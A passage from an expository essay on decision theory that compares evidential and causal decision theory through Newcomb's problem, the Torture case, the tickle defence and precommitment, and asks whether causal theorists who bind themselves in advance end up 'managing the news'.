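# Managing the news in causal decision theory: precommitment, evidence and one's own acts

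## News, causes and commitments: what the dispute is about

In the philosophy of rational choice, managing the news means picking an option because it would be a good sign, not because it makes anything better. A man manages the news if he stays away from the doctor because people in waiting rooms are more often ill than people elsewhere. Staying at home is weak evidence that he is healthy, but it does nothing for his health. In 1981 David Lewis used the phrase to criticize evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Lewis preferred causal decision theory (CDT), the rule to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probabilities of everything the act cannot influence.

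CDT ignores what an act merely indicates, so it looks immune to the charge of managing the news. Yet a follower of CDT who can commit herself in advance will sometimes bind herself to the act that EDT recommends, an act she would refuse if she came to the choice unbound. Whether she has managed the news or only arranged for something good to happen depends on what "managing the news" means, and on what exactly an agent takes into account about herself when she chooses. Philosophers have argued over the two theories for decades without reaching a consensus, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, partly blames writers for leaving their key concepts vague. The key terms therefore need to be defined first.

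### Newcomb's problem

Most of the argument relies on one example. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed what she will do, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it guessed that she would take that box alone. The predictor is highly accurate, with 99% of its guesses correct in the version that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) discusses. The predictor has now left, and nothing she does will change what the boxes contain.

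| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, he constructed it so that two standard principles of choice would conflict. One is dominance, the principle that an agent should choose an option that does better than its rival in every state of the world. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in each column of the table, so dominance favours it. The other is the principle of maximising expected utility, which favours one-boxing if the probabilities are conditional on the act.

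Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a form that isolates their difference. They take it from Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*. Divide the state of the world into upstream factors, K, which the present choice cannot causally affect, and downstream factors, C, which it can. Let u be the value of an outcome. Then the value of an act A is:

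EDT: Σ_K P(K | A) × Σ_C P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

CDT: Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

The inner sum, over C, is how well A would do on average if the upstream facts were K. It is the same in both lines. The outer sum averages those results over the ways the upstream facts might be, and the theories differ only in the weights they use. EDT weights each K by its probability on the supposition that the agent performs A, while CDT uses the probability she gives K regardless of which act she is considering. The CDT line also conditions on A, in P(C | K, A), but a causal theorist can accept that term because, with K held fixed, A bears on C only through what A brings about. This is why Gallow labels this part of the formula causal and P(K | A) evidential.

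Now the sums. Take "99% reliable" to mean that, whichever act she performs, the probability that the predictor foresaw it is 0.99. The only upstream factor that matters is whether the opaque box is full, and once that and the act are given, the payout follows. On EDT:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin. For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, or p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000 whatever p is.

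The value of p depends partly on what the agent expects herself to do. If she gives probability b to her own two-boxing, then p = 0.99 − 0.98b, because the predictor probably foresaw whatever she is likely to do. On CDT, an agent who is sure that she will one-box values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $991,000, while an agent who is sure that she will two-box values them at $10,000 and $11,000. EDT compares the confident one-boxer's figure for one-boxing, $990,000, with the confident two-boxer's figure for two-boxing, $11,000. A causal theorist sees this as a comparison between two different situations, only one of which the agent is in, whereas an evidential theorist sees it as a comparison between the amounts she should expect to receive.

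The predictor need not be very reliable. In Gallow's version, the guaranteed sum is $10,000 and the predictor is right 51% of the time, yet EDT still favours leaving the sure money, with an expected payoff of $510,000 against $500,000 for taking it. If the transparent box holds only $1,000, any reliability above 50.05% is enough.

Suppose that, before the predictor started work, someone offered to bind the CDT agent to one-boxing. She would "leap at" the offer, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, because what she does could still affect the contents of the box.

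### Two senses of managing the news

In a broad sense, an agent manages the news whenever she chooses the option she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. This is little more than EDT restated. Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is a founding text of the theory, saw no fault in it. He held that it makes no difference whether you rank two options as acts or as items of news, "for you make the news" (quoted by Gallow). He was mostly right, because an act that would be good news is usually also good policy. For example, a student who would be glad to learn that she had revised for her exam has good reason to revise, because revising raises the mark.

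The damaging sense is the narrow one, in which an agent gives something up for evidence of a good state that her choice does nothing to bring about. Isaacs and Levinstein built a case called Torture to isolate this. John's captors have tossed a fair coin, and on tails they will torture him. In each of two rounds a light flashes in his cell, red with 90% probability on tails and green with 90% probability on heads. If he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round shows red however the coin landed. His captors then wipe his memory of the round, and he is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He sees red. If he does not pay, he is 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, seeing red because he rigged the device in the first, so his confidence is lower, somewhere between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore favours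 paying, provided he minds torture sufficiently more than losing a dollar. But the coin has already landed and no later decision depends on what he believes, so paying lowers his confidence that he will be tortured without affecting whether he will be.

Neither sense covers plain self-deception, such as taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the evidentialist Arif Ahmed that EDT does not recommend such self-deception.

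When a follower of EDT one-boxes, she manages the news in the broad sense. Causal theorists say she also does so in the narrow sense, because she gives up $1,000 for a sign that the box is full. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that followers of EDT manage the news in the narrow sense, but they do not accept Newcomb's problem as proof, because an agent can one-box for reasons unrelated to signs. Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, a rival theory, an agent should, roughly, follow the plan she would have chosen at the start of her life to be bound by from then on. Followers of this theory one-box because the act fits that plan. Whether an agent manages the news in the narrow sense therefore depends on her reasons as well as her choice.

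People who argue about managing the news do not always notice that they mean different things by it. In an online exchange about EDT in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, the commenter JesseClifton wrote that managing the news is simply what EDT does by definition, and that the theory is problematic for that reason. Another participant replied that, if the phrase means only this, there is nothing obviously wrong with managing news about one's own decisions, and preferred to keep the phrase for particular cases in which an agent seems to make a mistake. The two may disagree about less than it appears, and the same ambiguity affects the claim that CDT also leads to news management. In the broad sense, that claim is easy to support, since an agent who binds herself before the prediction does what she would be gladdest to learn she had done. But her commitment helps to fill the box, so she is not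 thereby managing the news in the narrow sense. Showing that CDT leads to news management in the narrow sense requires a case in which an agent who follows it gives something up for a mere sign of a good outcome and gets nothing else.

### Conditioning, intervention, policies and precommitment

Conditioning is revising probabilities by supposing or learning that something is true. Someone who sees the barometer fall thinks rain more likely, and her new probability is P(rain | low reading). Intervention is supposing that a variable gets its value from outside, without inferring anything about its causes. If she pushes the needle down with her finger, she gets the same low reading but learns nothing about the weather, so P(rain | do(low reading)) equals P(rain). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do( ) notation.

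Sjölander makes the contrast exact by writing an equation for each variable, which fixes its value from its causes and a random term for everything the model leaves out. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation and replacing the variable with a constant in the others. His running example is a genetic lesion that inclines people to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. The lesion distorts a comparison between the average utility of people who smoke and that of people who do not, because smokers carry it more often. If we instead compare the average utility there would be if everyone smoked with the average if no one did, the lesion is equally common in both cases and only the effects of smoking count. EDT ranks acts by the conditional average, E(U | A = a), and CDT by the interventional one, E(U(a)), both as the agent estimates them. The two formulas for Newcomb's problem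 differ in the same way. Intervening on an act changes nothing upstream of it, so P(K | do(A)) equals P(K), the weight that CDT uses.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation one might make. "Take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain, and otherwise leave it" is a policy. A person can adopt it on Sunday for the whole week, before seeing any of the forecasts.

A precommitment is an earlier act that fixes a later act or policy by making the alternative unavailable. A guest who hands her car keys to the host before her first drink has precommitted to going home some other way. Merely resolving to take a taxi is not a precommitment, because she will still have her keys at midnight. The distinction matters for CDT because an agent who has only resolved to one-box can still take both boxes when she stands before them, and she will still judge that doing so gets her $1,000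 more.

### What an agent can condition on

The objection to EDT is that it conditions on the agent's present act. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the inferences this allows with a woman who may take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1 bill, we should suspect that she knew of a reason to, such as someone nearby paying $1,000 apiece for such bills. If we instead intervene and put the $1 bill in her hand, we have no reason to suspect such a buyer, and she is left $99 worse off. CDT forbids inferences from the act the agent is now considering to the state of the world.

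CDT allows an agent to forecast what she will do later. Someone who knows that she will finish a packet of biscuits if it is in the house can leave it in the shop, treating her later eating as an event in the world that her present choice affects. In a case that Isaacs and Levinstein call Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box before the agent chooses, unless she pays them $1. The predictor is highly reliable about both whether she will pay and which boxes she will take. A follower of EDT foresees that she will take both boxes if she learns the contents, whatever they are, and will one-box if she doesn't. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she expects about $11,000 conditional on not paying and $989,999 conditional on paying, so she pays. A follower of CDT foresees that she will two-box either way, and since paying cannot alter what is already in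 the box, she keeps her dollar. The two theories disagree over whether to evaluate paying, a present act, by treating it as evidence of what was predicted.

The two theories agree about observations. Yudkowsky and Soares write the quantity that CDT maximises as E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x), where V is the value of the outcome. The agent intervenes on her act and conditions on what she has seen. After observing x, she replaces P(K) with P(K | x) and uses the new probability to choose. If she glimpses a million dollars in the opaque box, her p goes to 1, and she takes both boxes for $1,001,000. CDT therefore excludes only one source of evidence, the act that the agent is now choosing. Any argument that it leads to news management without conditioning on that act has to rely on forecasts or observations.

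The same act can fill all these roles in turn. Suppose the predictor fills the boxes on Tuesday and the agent chooses on Friday. On Monday she can forecast whether she will one-box, and ask how a commitment would change her choice and what the predictor would then put in the box. On Friday one-boxing is her present act, and under CDT she may not infer the box's contents from it. By Saturday, if she has taken the one box home unopened, she remembers the act and it is as good as any other evidence, so a causal decision theorist should be 99% confident that the box contains a million dollars.

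## The charge that evidential decision theory manages the news, and the evidentialist answer

EDT uses the one source of evidence that CDT excludes, the agent's present act, and causal theorists say that using it is a mistake. Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out a causal alternative in 1978, and in 1981 Lewis called the alleged mistake "managing the news".

### The causalist charge

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, base rational choice on what would happen if a person performed each act open to her. Their theory weights each outcome of an act by the probability of a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". EDT weights the outcome by its probability given the act. The two weights differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. For example, if a neighbour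 is carrying an umbrella, it will probably rain, but handing her an umbrella would not make rain any likelier.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, traces the dispute over Newcomb's problem to the difference between indicative and counterfactual conditionals. One-boxers rely on the indicative conditional that if an agent takes one box, she will be a millionaire. Two-boxers rely on the counterfactual that if an agent left the transparent box behind, she would be $1,000 poorer than if she had taken it. Lewis excludes "backtracking" counterfactuals, which reason from an act to what must have led up to it, as in "if she were to one-box, the predictor would have foreseen it". With those excluded, both sides can accept both conditionals, but they disagree about which should guide the choice.

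The phrase "managing the news" comes from the opening of Lewis's *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). Lewis admired Jeffrey's theory for its simplicity and power, and he thought its advice was good in ordinary cases, where good signs are also good causes. But in Newcomb problems, he wrote, it "commends an irrational policy of managing the news" about things the agent cannot control. He acknowledged that many of his opponents understood the issues very well and still disagreed.

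In Newcomb's problem, EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, a difference of $979,000. The effects of the act favor two-boxing by $1,000, since leaving the transparent box costs that much whatever the opaque box holds. The $980,000 in favor of one-boxing comes entirely from P(K | A), which reflects the news the act carries. The probability that the opaque box is full is 0.99 given that she one-boxes and 0.01 given that she two-boxes, and 0.98 × $1,000,000 is $980,000. CDT replaces P(K | A) with P(K), which removes this $980,000 advantage, so if Lewis located the fault correctly, CDT cannot share it.

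Many philosophers have found the charge convincing. Podgorski (2022) reports in *Tournament Decision Theory* that lay intuitions about Newcomb's problem are split but that most decision theorists have come to favour two-boxing. He mentions the complaint about managing the news as one reason.

### Why Newcomb's problem does not prove it

Isaacs and Levinstein believe the charge but reject the usual proof of it, partly because the right answer to Newcomb's problem is still in dispute. Using P(K | A) looks odd if one focuses on the fact that A cannot affect K. But an agent who wants to know how well off she will be if she does A should, it seems, consider only the possibilities in which she does A, and among those K has probability P(K | A). Anyone persuaded by this will not regard one-boxing as a blunder.

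Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to ask what would happen if her decision procedure, understood abstractly like a computer program, gave one output or another. A predictor who runs a copy of the procedure will get the same output she does. FDT therefore counts the prediction as downstream of the procedure, although it is upstream of her reaching for the boxes. FDT's formula uses P(K) rather than P(K | A), as CDT's does, and differs only in which factors count as upstream. A follower of FDT one-boxes because she thinks her procedure controls the prediction, and the news value of the act plays no part. Causal theorists may call this bad metaphysics, but they cannot accuse her of managing the news, and the same goes for one-boxers who follow Meacham's cohesive theory.

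One-boxing alone therefore does not prove the charge. To prove it, a causal theorist needs a case in which EDT recommends something plainly foolish that other standard theories reject. Isaacs and Levinstein find the earlier candidates inadequate. In Frank Arntzenius's case, a predictor foresees whether an agent's bets will win, but the follower of EDT loses only in the long run, and such a predictor is peculiar. XOR Blackmail, by Soares and Fallenstein, also needs an exotic predictor, whereas Torture needs only a prisoner who knows how he tends to behave.

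### Torture, step by step

In Torture, John sees a red light, which is a 90% reliable sign that the coin landed tails and his captors will torture him. He does not know which of the two rounds this is. For $1, he can make any later light red regardless of the coin. He is certain that he always responds to red in the same way.

If he is someone who does not pay, the light carries information and the chance of torture remains 90%. If he is someone who pays, he might be in either of two histories. He may see red in both rounds, in which case only the first light carries information and the chance is 90%. Or he may see green first and red second, in which case both lights carry information but cancel out, and the chance is 50%. He cannot tell which history is his, so his confidence that he will be tortured lies between 50% and 90%.

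To find where the answer lies between the two, suppose that 2,000 prisoners go through the procedure, and that the coin lands tails for 1,000 and heads for the other 1,000. The table shows how many prisoners see each sequence of lights if they all refuse to pay, and how many do if they all pay whenever they see red.

| Lights seen | Tails, refuse | Heads, refuse | Tails, pay | Heads, pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
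| Red, red | 810 | 10 | 900 | 100 |
| Red, green | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, red | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Green, green | 10 | 810 | 10 | 810 |
| Total sightings of red | 1,800 | 200 | 1,890 | 290 |

Prisoners who refuse see red 2,000 times, and 1,800 of those sightings (90%) are by prisoners whose coin landed tails. For prisoners who pay, the figure is 1,890 out of 2,180 (86.7%). The payments turn every "red, green" into "red, red", which adds 90 sightings on tails and 90 on heads. Because the added sightings are evenly split, they lower the overall percentage on tails. The captors still torture 1,000 prisoners out of 2,000, the same number as if nobody had paid.

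EDT recommends that John pay, because the probability of torture is 86.7% given that he pays and 90% given that he doesn't. Even if he ends up paying in both rounds, a drop of 3.3 percentage points is worth $2 to anyone who minds torture more than losing about $61. CDT and FDT both recommend that he keep his money, since the coin depends neither on his act nor on his decision procedure.

This calculation is open to challenge because it treats John's evidence as "I am seeing red now" and relies on the share of such moments that belong to tails. Some philosophers hold that evidence about one's own place in the world, such as which round it is, should not change one's beliefs about what the world is like. Isaacs and Levinstein follow Michael Titelbaum in calling this view the Relevance Limiting Thesis. On this view, John learns only that he sees red at least once. Of the 2,000 prisoners, 990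 on tails and 190 on heads see red at least once, whether they pay or refuse. His confidence in torture is therefore 990 out of 1,180, or 83.9%, either way. Since paying brings no good news, he should save his dollar according to EDT.

The same dispute arises throughout the study of self-locating belief, which concerns what one should believe when unsure who or when one is. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) compares three rules. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each possible world by how many observers in it have one's present evidence, counting each moment of observation separately. It gives 86.7% for a John who pays. The second rule weights each world by the proportion of its observations that match one's own. It also gives 86.7%, because John makes exactly two observations in every case. The third rule only discards worlds in which nobody has the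 evidence, and gives 83.9%.

Isaacs and Levinstein say that most philosophers reject the Relevance Limiting Thesis, partly because of consequences like this one. If each green flash is replaced by the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash by green, red, red, John is bound to see both colours at least once. The thesis then implies that the flashes give him no evidence about the coin, although he can plainly see which sequence is more common on tails.

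Isaacs and Levinstein's argument also works if the thesis is accepted. Adapting a device of Titelbaum's, they add a second fair coin that decides which round's light is bright and which is dim. John never has the same experience twice, so "I see a dim red light at some point" picks out a single moment, and the thesis no longer blocks the inference. The answer is again 90% if he refuses and 86.7% if he pays. But John must still be certain that he treats dim red and bright red alike. If he is looking at a dim red light in the second round, any earlier rigging happened when he saw a bright one, and paying now is evidence of that rigging only if the two decisions are correlated. For readers who think that losing one's memory is a failure of rationality, they offer a version with twins who are sure to choose alike.

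### The agent makes the news

Jeffrey remarked in 1965, before Newcomb's problem was in print, that the agent makes the news, but an evidentialist might still offer this as a reply to Lewis. The remark is true of John's act, because if he pays, he makes it true that he pays. But he does not make it true that the coin landed heads, which is the news he hopes for.

This may take too narrow a view of what an agent can bring about. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, develop the idea from an example Michael Dummett published in 1954. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it turns out not to contain a bill. This continues for months, and no investigation reveals an ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for the man to go on saying it. One objection is that he is gathering evidence about something he could settle by opening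 the envelope. Dummett replied that the evidence is "not merely collected but brought about". Price and Liu turn the example into a Newcomb problem by adding a charge of tuppence for each "Click!". Saying nothing now leaves the man tuppence better off whether or not there is a bill inside, yet if he pays, he receives no bills.

By 1964 Dummett was willing to speak of backward causation in such cases. If he was right, CDT itself recommends paying the tuppence. Price and Liu turn this into a dilemma for causal theorists. If they decide what causes what by a test unconnected with rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects, they must explain why rational choice should conform to that test when a reliable pattern in the world does not. If they instead count A as a cause of B when it makes sense to do A for the sake of B, nobody can use causal facts to decide whether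 one-boxing is rational, because those facts depend on the answer.

The dilemma has some force in Newcomb's problem, where people who one-box end up with more money, but it doesn't help in Torture. The man who says "Click!" can point to months without bills, and he could compare his post with his neighbours'. John has no such record, because half of those who pay and half of those who refuse are tortured. If "bringing about" means belonging to a pattern that an agent could exploit, then paying does not bring about heads even in Dummett's generous sense.

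### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Followers of EDT tend to leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and followers of CDT with a thousand. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a million to choose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrationality will be rewarded.

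Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept that moral, and concluded with regret that they do not. A predictor might announce that he will leave a million dollars for anyone he expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. For an agent who believes him, making the rewarded choice is excellent news, so EDT counts that choice as rational and the announcement contradicts itself. Someone who follows EDT can therefore never expect, when she chooses, that the money is reserved for people who violate EDT. Lewis called the result a standoff.

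Arif Ahmed and Huw Price revived the taunt as an argument in 2012. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out its steps. One-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing, and everyone can see that it does, so CDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse. Isaacs and Levinstein apply the same steps to Torture. Refusing has a higher average return than paying, as everyone can see, so EDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse. In the table, the 2,000 payers hand over a total of $2,180, an average of $1.09 each, and suffer exactly as much torture as refusers.

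This does not quite overturn Lewis's standoff. His point concerned what an agent expects when choosing, and when John sees red, he expects to do better by paying. An evidentialist could say that John should compare himself with everyone now looking at a red light, and that payers in this group have a lower rate of torture per sighting. But that tally counts a prisoner twice if he sees red twice, although his captors torture him only once. The payers improve their rate by adding sightings, much as a hospital could lower its deaths per admission by admitting each patient twice. Counting prisoners is surely the right way to measure who does better.

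Weatherson wants to retire the argument, and he supports this with a case that involves no memory loss. A player called Chooser sees how a fair coin lands, then announces "Up" or "Down". A Demon hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The Demon has not seen the coin, but has predicted Chooser's strategy with near-perfect accuracy. Chooser's payoffs are as follows.

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
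|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, every sensible theory recommends Up. On tails, EDT compares the two cases in which the Demon has predicted her strategy correctly. If her strategy is to say Up however the coin lands, the Demon learns nothing from her announcement and guesses at random, so she can expect 34, the average of 40 and 28. If her strategy is to say Down on tails, the Demon works out how the coin landed and she gets 44. EDT therefore recommends Down. But with this strategy the Demon can also work out when the coin landed heads, and she then gets 40, so over many games she averages 42. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT says Up on tails as well. The Demon learns nothing, all four payoffs for Up are equally likely, and she averages 127.

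If the payoff of 400 were instead below 60, followers of EDT would average more than followers of Gallow's theory. Yet this change would not affect what followers of either theory choose after tails, the only point at which the theories differ. Weatherson concludes that the taunt measures which theory one would have been best off adopting at the start, and that followers of EDT and CDT do not choose on that basis. He claims only that a defender of EDT cannot use the taunt consistently, not that the case refutes EDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise holds that the evidentialist's riches do not vindicate her theory, because her success in Newcomb problems does not generalise.

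Ian Wells constructed a two-stage game in which followers of EDT are sure to finish poorer than followers of CDT, because they pay in the first stage to restrict their own choices in the second. Ahmed replied that the comparison is unfair because the two kinds of player have different expectations about what they will do later, and so do not face the same problem in the first stage. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this reply. Weatherson thinks it proves too much, since one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about themselves, and hence about what is in the opaque box. If that makes a comparison unfair, the taunt also fails in Newcomb's problem, for which one-boxers devised it.

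Causal theorists can also measure success differently. In *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, Gallow has the two-boxer conclude that rational people are distinguished by the wealth they create in the long run, not by the wealth they end up with. A two-boxer adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor left her. By the same measure, John creates no wealth when he pays, and he loses a dollar.

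### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells defended EDT in the early 1980s by denying that it gives the advice Lewis objected to. His argument, now known as the tickle defence, is that an act is often a sign of some hidden state only because the state affects the agent's beliefs and desires, which then produce the act. If she can already feel the desire, the "tickle", she has the bad news before she acts, and the act gives her no further evidence of the state.

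The example of a genetic lesion that both inclines people to smoke and raises their risk of cancer shows how this works. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 80% of people with the lesion crave cigarettes, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of those with the craving, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it, and the lesion has no other influence on smoking. Someone who did not know whether she had the craving would put her chance of having the lesion at 51% if she smoked and 7% if she did not, so EDT could recommend abstaining for the sake of the news. But a woman who notices the craving already puts her chance at 67%. Because the lesion affects smoking only through the craving, that figure stays the same whether or not she smokes. In symbols, P(K | A, tickle) = P(K | tickle). EDT then recommends smoking if she enjoys it, as CDT does.

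The defence assumes that the hidden state affects the choice only through the agent's motives and that she knows those motives well enough. Both assumptions are reasonable for cravings, but the defence is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem. Eells held that the predictor must work from the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent who knows them will learn nothing more about the prediction from her choice and will take both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein think it unclear whether this argument succeeds. If it does, followers of EDT who take both boxes can no longer defend the theory by arguing that it makes them richer. An evidentialist can therefore use either Eells's defence of EDT in Newcomb's problem or Ahmed and Price's, but not both.

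According to Isaacs and Levinstein, the defence fails outright in Torture. John's earlier choice, rather than any feeling that preceded it, may have rigged the light. By stipulation he chooses the same way each time, so if he pays now he is certain that he paid on any earlier red, and if he refuses now he is certain that he refused. However well he knows his own desires, he still learns something further from his act, unless he could already tell for certain from those desires what he would do. In that case he has nothing left to deliberate about, as Lewis said of an agent sure of her choice.

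The case depends partly on the stipulation, perhaps more than Isaacs and Levinstein allow. They say the case still holds if John is a little less than certain of choosing alike. That is right if something other than his known motives links the two choices. But if the only link is motives that he can fully inspect, and each choice departs from them at random, he learns nothing about an earlier payment from this one, and the tickle defence applies again.

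Another repair is to require that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best once the agent supposes he has settled on it. Jeffrey added such a requirement to his own theory. Once John supposes he has settled on paying, he is 86.7% confident of torture whether or not he hands over the dollar, so he would do better to keep it. Paying is therefore not ratifiable, but refusing is. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the requirement would probably change EDT's verdict, but they doubt the requirement because in some decision problems no option satisfies it.

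### Choosing on evidence and tampering with beliefs

Unlike Eells, Ahmed accepts in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) that the theory has strange consequences, and he defends them. It recommends options that signal good news without causing it, and options that scramble their own signals of bad news. In his view, we are wrong to imagine that our choices come from some part of us that acts on the world without being subject to it. He compares decision-making to digestion because outside influences affect both. If so, an agent's own choices are evidence about the world like anything else in it, and he sees no reason to leave them out.

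He does distinguish choosing on evidence from tampering with one's beliefs. As Isaacs and Levinstein report his view, a theory counts as an ostrich theory if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly. EDT does not, because its formula uses P(K | A), the probability of K that the agent now assigns on the supposition that she does A. Suppose John considers a pill that would leave him certain of release. His present probability of torture is the same on the supposition that he takes the pill as on the supposition that he does not. The pill would change what he believed afterwards, but EDT does not use those later beliefs to evaluate the choice.

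Isaacs and Levinstein compare Torture with a company that predicts migraines. It warns its customers the day before each attack, and for a fee it will also send false warnings, so that any single warning is less alarming. EDT does not recommend paying the fee, because the customer's risk of a migraine today is the same either way. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid the fee last year, since the warning might then be false. John is in a similar position to the customer who has just been warned. Rigging the light now does not affect his present confidence, since he has already seen red. He pays because paying now is a sign that he paid before, in which case the red light is weaker evidence.

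Ahmed's distinction therefore shows that EDT does not advise John to tamper with his beliefs, but it does not make the advice any better. John reasons correctly from his evidence, including the evidence of his own act, without manipulating his present beliefs, and he still ends up paying a dollar to learn that his light may have been rigged. Isaacs and Levinstein decline to argue about what counts as an ostrich. They object that the dollar buys him nothing except good news, and it is hard to see how Ahmed's distinction answers this.

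An evidentialist who wants to save the dollar could adopt the rule for self-locating belief that only discards worlds without the evidence. That works in the original case but fails once the lights differ in brightness. DiGiovanni has a different objection to this move. He argues that a person's beliefs about the world should not depend on which theory of choice she favours or how much she cares about other people. He would rather keep EDT together with SIA or its proportional rival, and accept that an agent may act differently depending on whether she has had a chance to commit herself. For example, he argues that an agent offered a series of bets that together guarantee a loss should refuse the combination if she can bind herself beforehand. If she has not done so, she does nothing wrong by taking the later bet when it looks favourable. If John follows EDT in this way, he will pay when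 he sees red. Before the first light, when torture is an even chance whatever his policy, he would also give up to $1.09 for someone to stop him from paying.

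## The view that precommitment leads causal decision theorists to the same choices

Followers of CDT, like followers of EDT, will sometimes pay to restrict their own later choices. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who gets the chance early enough will pay a great deal to commit herself to taking one box, although CDT tells her to take both once they are in front of her.

The idea comes naturally to people who don't favor EDT. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that when he taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidentialists. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, a case in which EDT says to take both. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million is there. If a causal theorist has to accept that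 argument, she seems badly placed to accuse one-boxers of managing the news. How much of the argument she has to accept depends on when the commitment happens.

### Binding before the prediction

Suppose the predictor examines the agent on Tuesday and fills the boxes that evening, and the agent chooses on Friday. On Monday someone offers to put a lock she cannot open on the transparent box, so that on Friday she can take only the opaque box. The predictor will know about the lock, and is 99% reliable whatever she takes.

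To value the offer she has to forecast her own behaviour. She follows CDT, so she knows that if she is free on Friday she will take both boxes. On Monday, then, CDT gives these values:

Accept the lock: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Stay free: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She accepts, and would pay up to $979,000 for the chance. EDT uses exactly these sums to rank one-boxing and two-boxing on Friday. The break-even reliability is also the same, at 50.05%.

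However, the probabilities in the two calculations mean different things. On Friday, EDT uses P(full | one-box), the probability that the box, which has already been filled or left empty, is full given that she now one-boxes. On Monday, CDT uses P(full | do(lock)), the probability that the box will be full if someone fits the lock. The lock affects what the predictor finds on Tuesday, which determines what goes into the box. In the notation of the two formulas, the contents of the box belong to K on Friday and to C on Monday. On Monday, K still includes such things as how the predictor works, but she infers nothing about these from the option she is considering and gives them the same probability whether she accepts or refuses.

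The two kinds of probability coincide here because of the causal structure. In an online discussion, *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, one participant points out that P(s | do(a)) equals P(s | a) when the act has only outgoing arrows in the causal diagram, so that nothing in the model influences it. Friday's choice has an incoming arrow, because the state of mind that the predictor examined on Tuesday also helps to produce the choice. Monday's choice can have causes too, but in this case they don't make the two probabilities differ. The predictor is equally reliable about everyone, so whatever inclined her to accept the lock bears on the contents of the box only through its effect on what she will take.

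The lock's value depends on the probability q she gives to one-boxing on Friday without it. Leaving her choice open is worth q × $990,000 + (1 − q) × $11,000, and the lock adds (1 − q) × $979,000. That is $881,100 for someone who gives herself a 10% chance of one-boxing, and nothing for someone certain she will one-box. The lock is therefore worth most to people who are surest that CDT is right and that they will act on it.

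### What the lock buys

None of this troubles causal theorists. Schwarz, who is one of them, calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. Her commitment causes the money to be put in the box. She gives up the $1,000 to bring about that effect, so she is not managing the news in the narrow sense.

Friday looks worse, because she walks away from $1,000 in plain view when leaving it there no longer achieves anything. A spectator who arrived that morning might well think she was doing it for the sake of the news. Schwarz answers that she isn't deciding anything on Friday, because by binding herself she in effect turned her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. He concludes that a rational agent might end up one-boxing, even though an agent cannot rationally decide to one-box.

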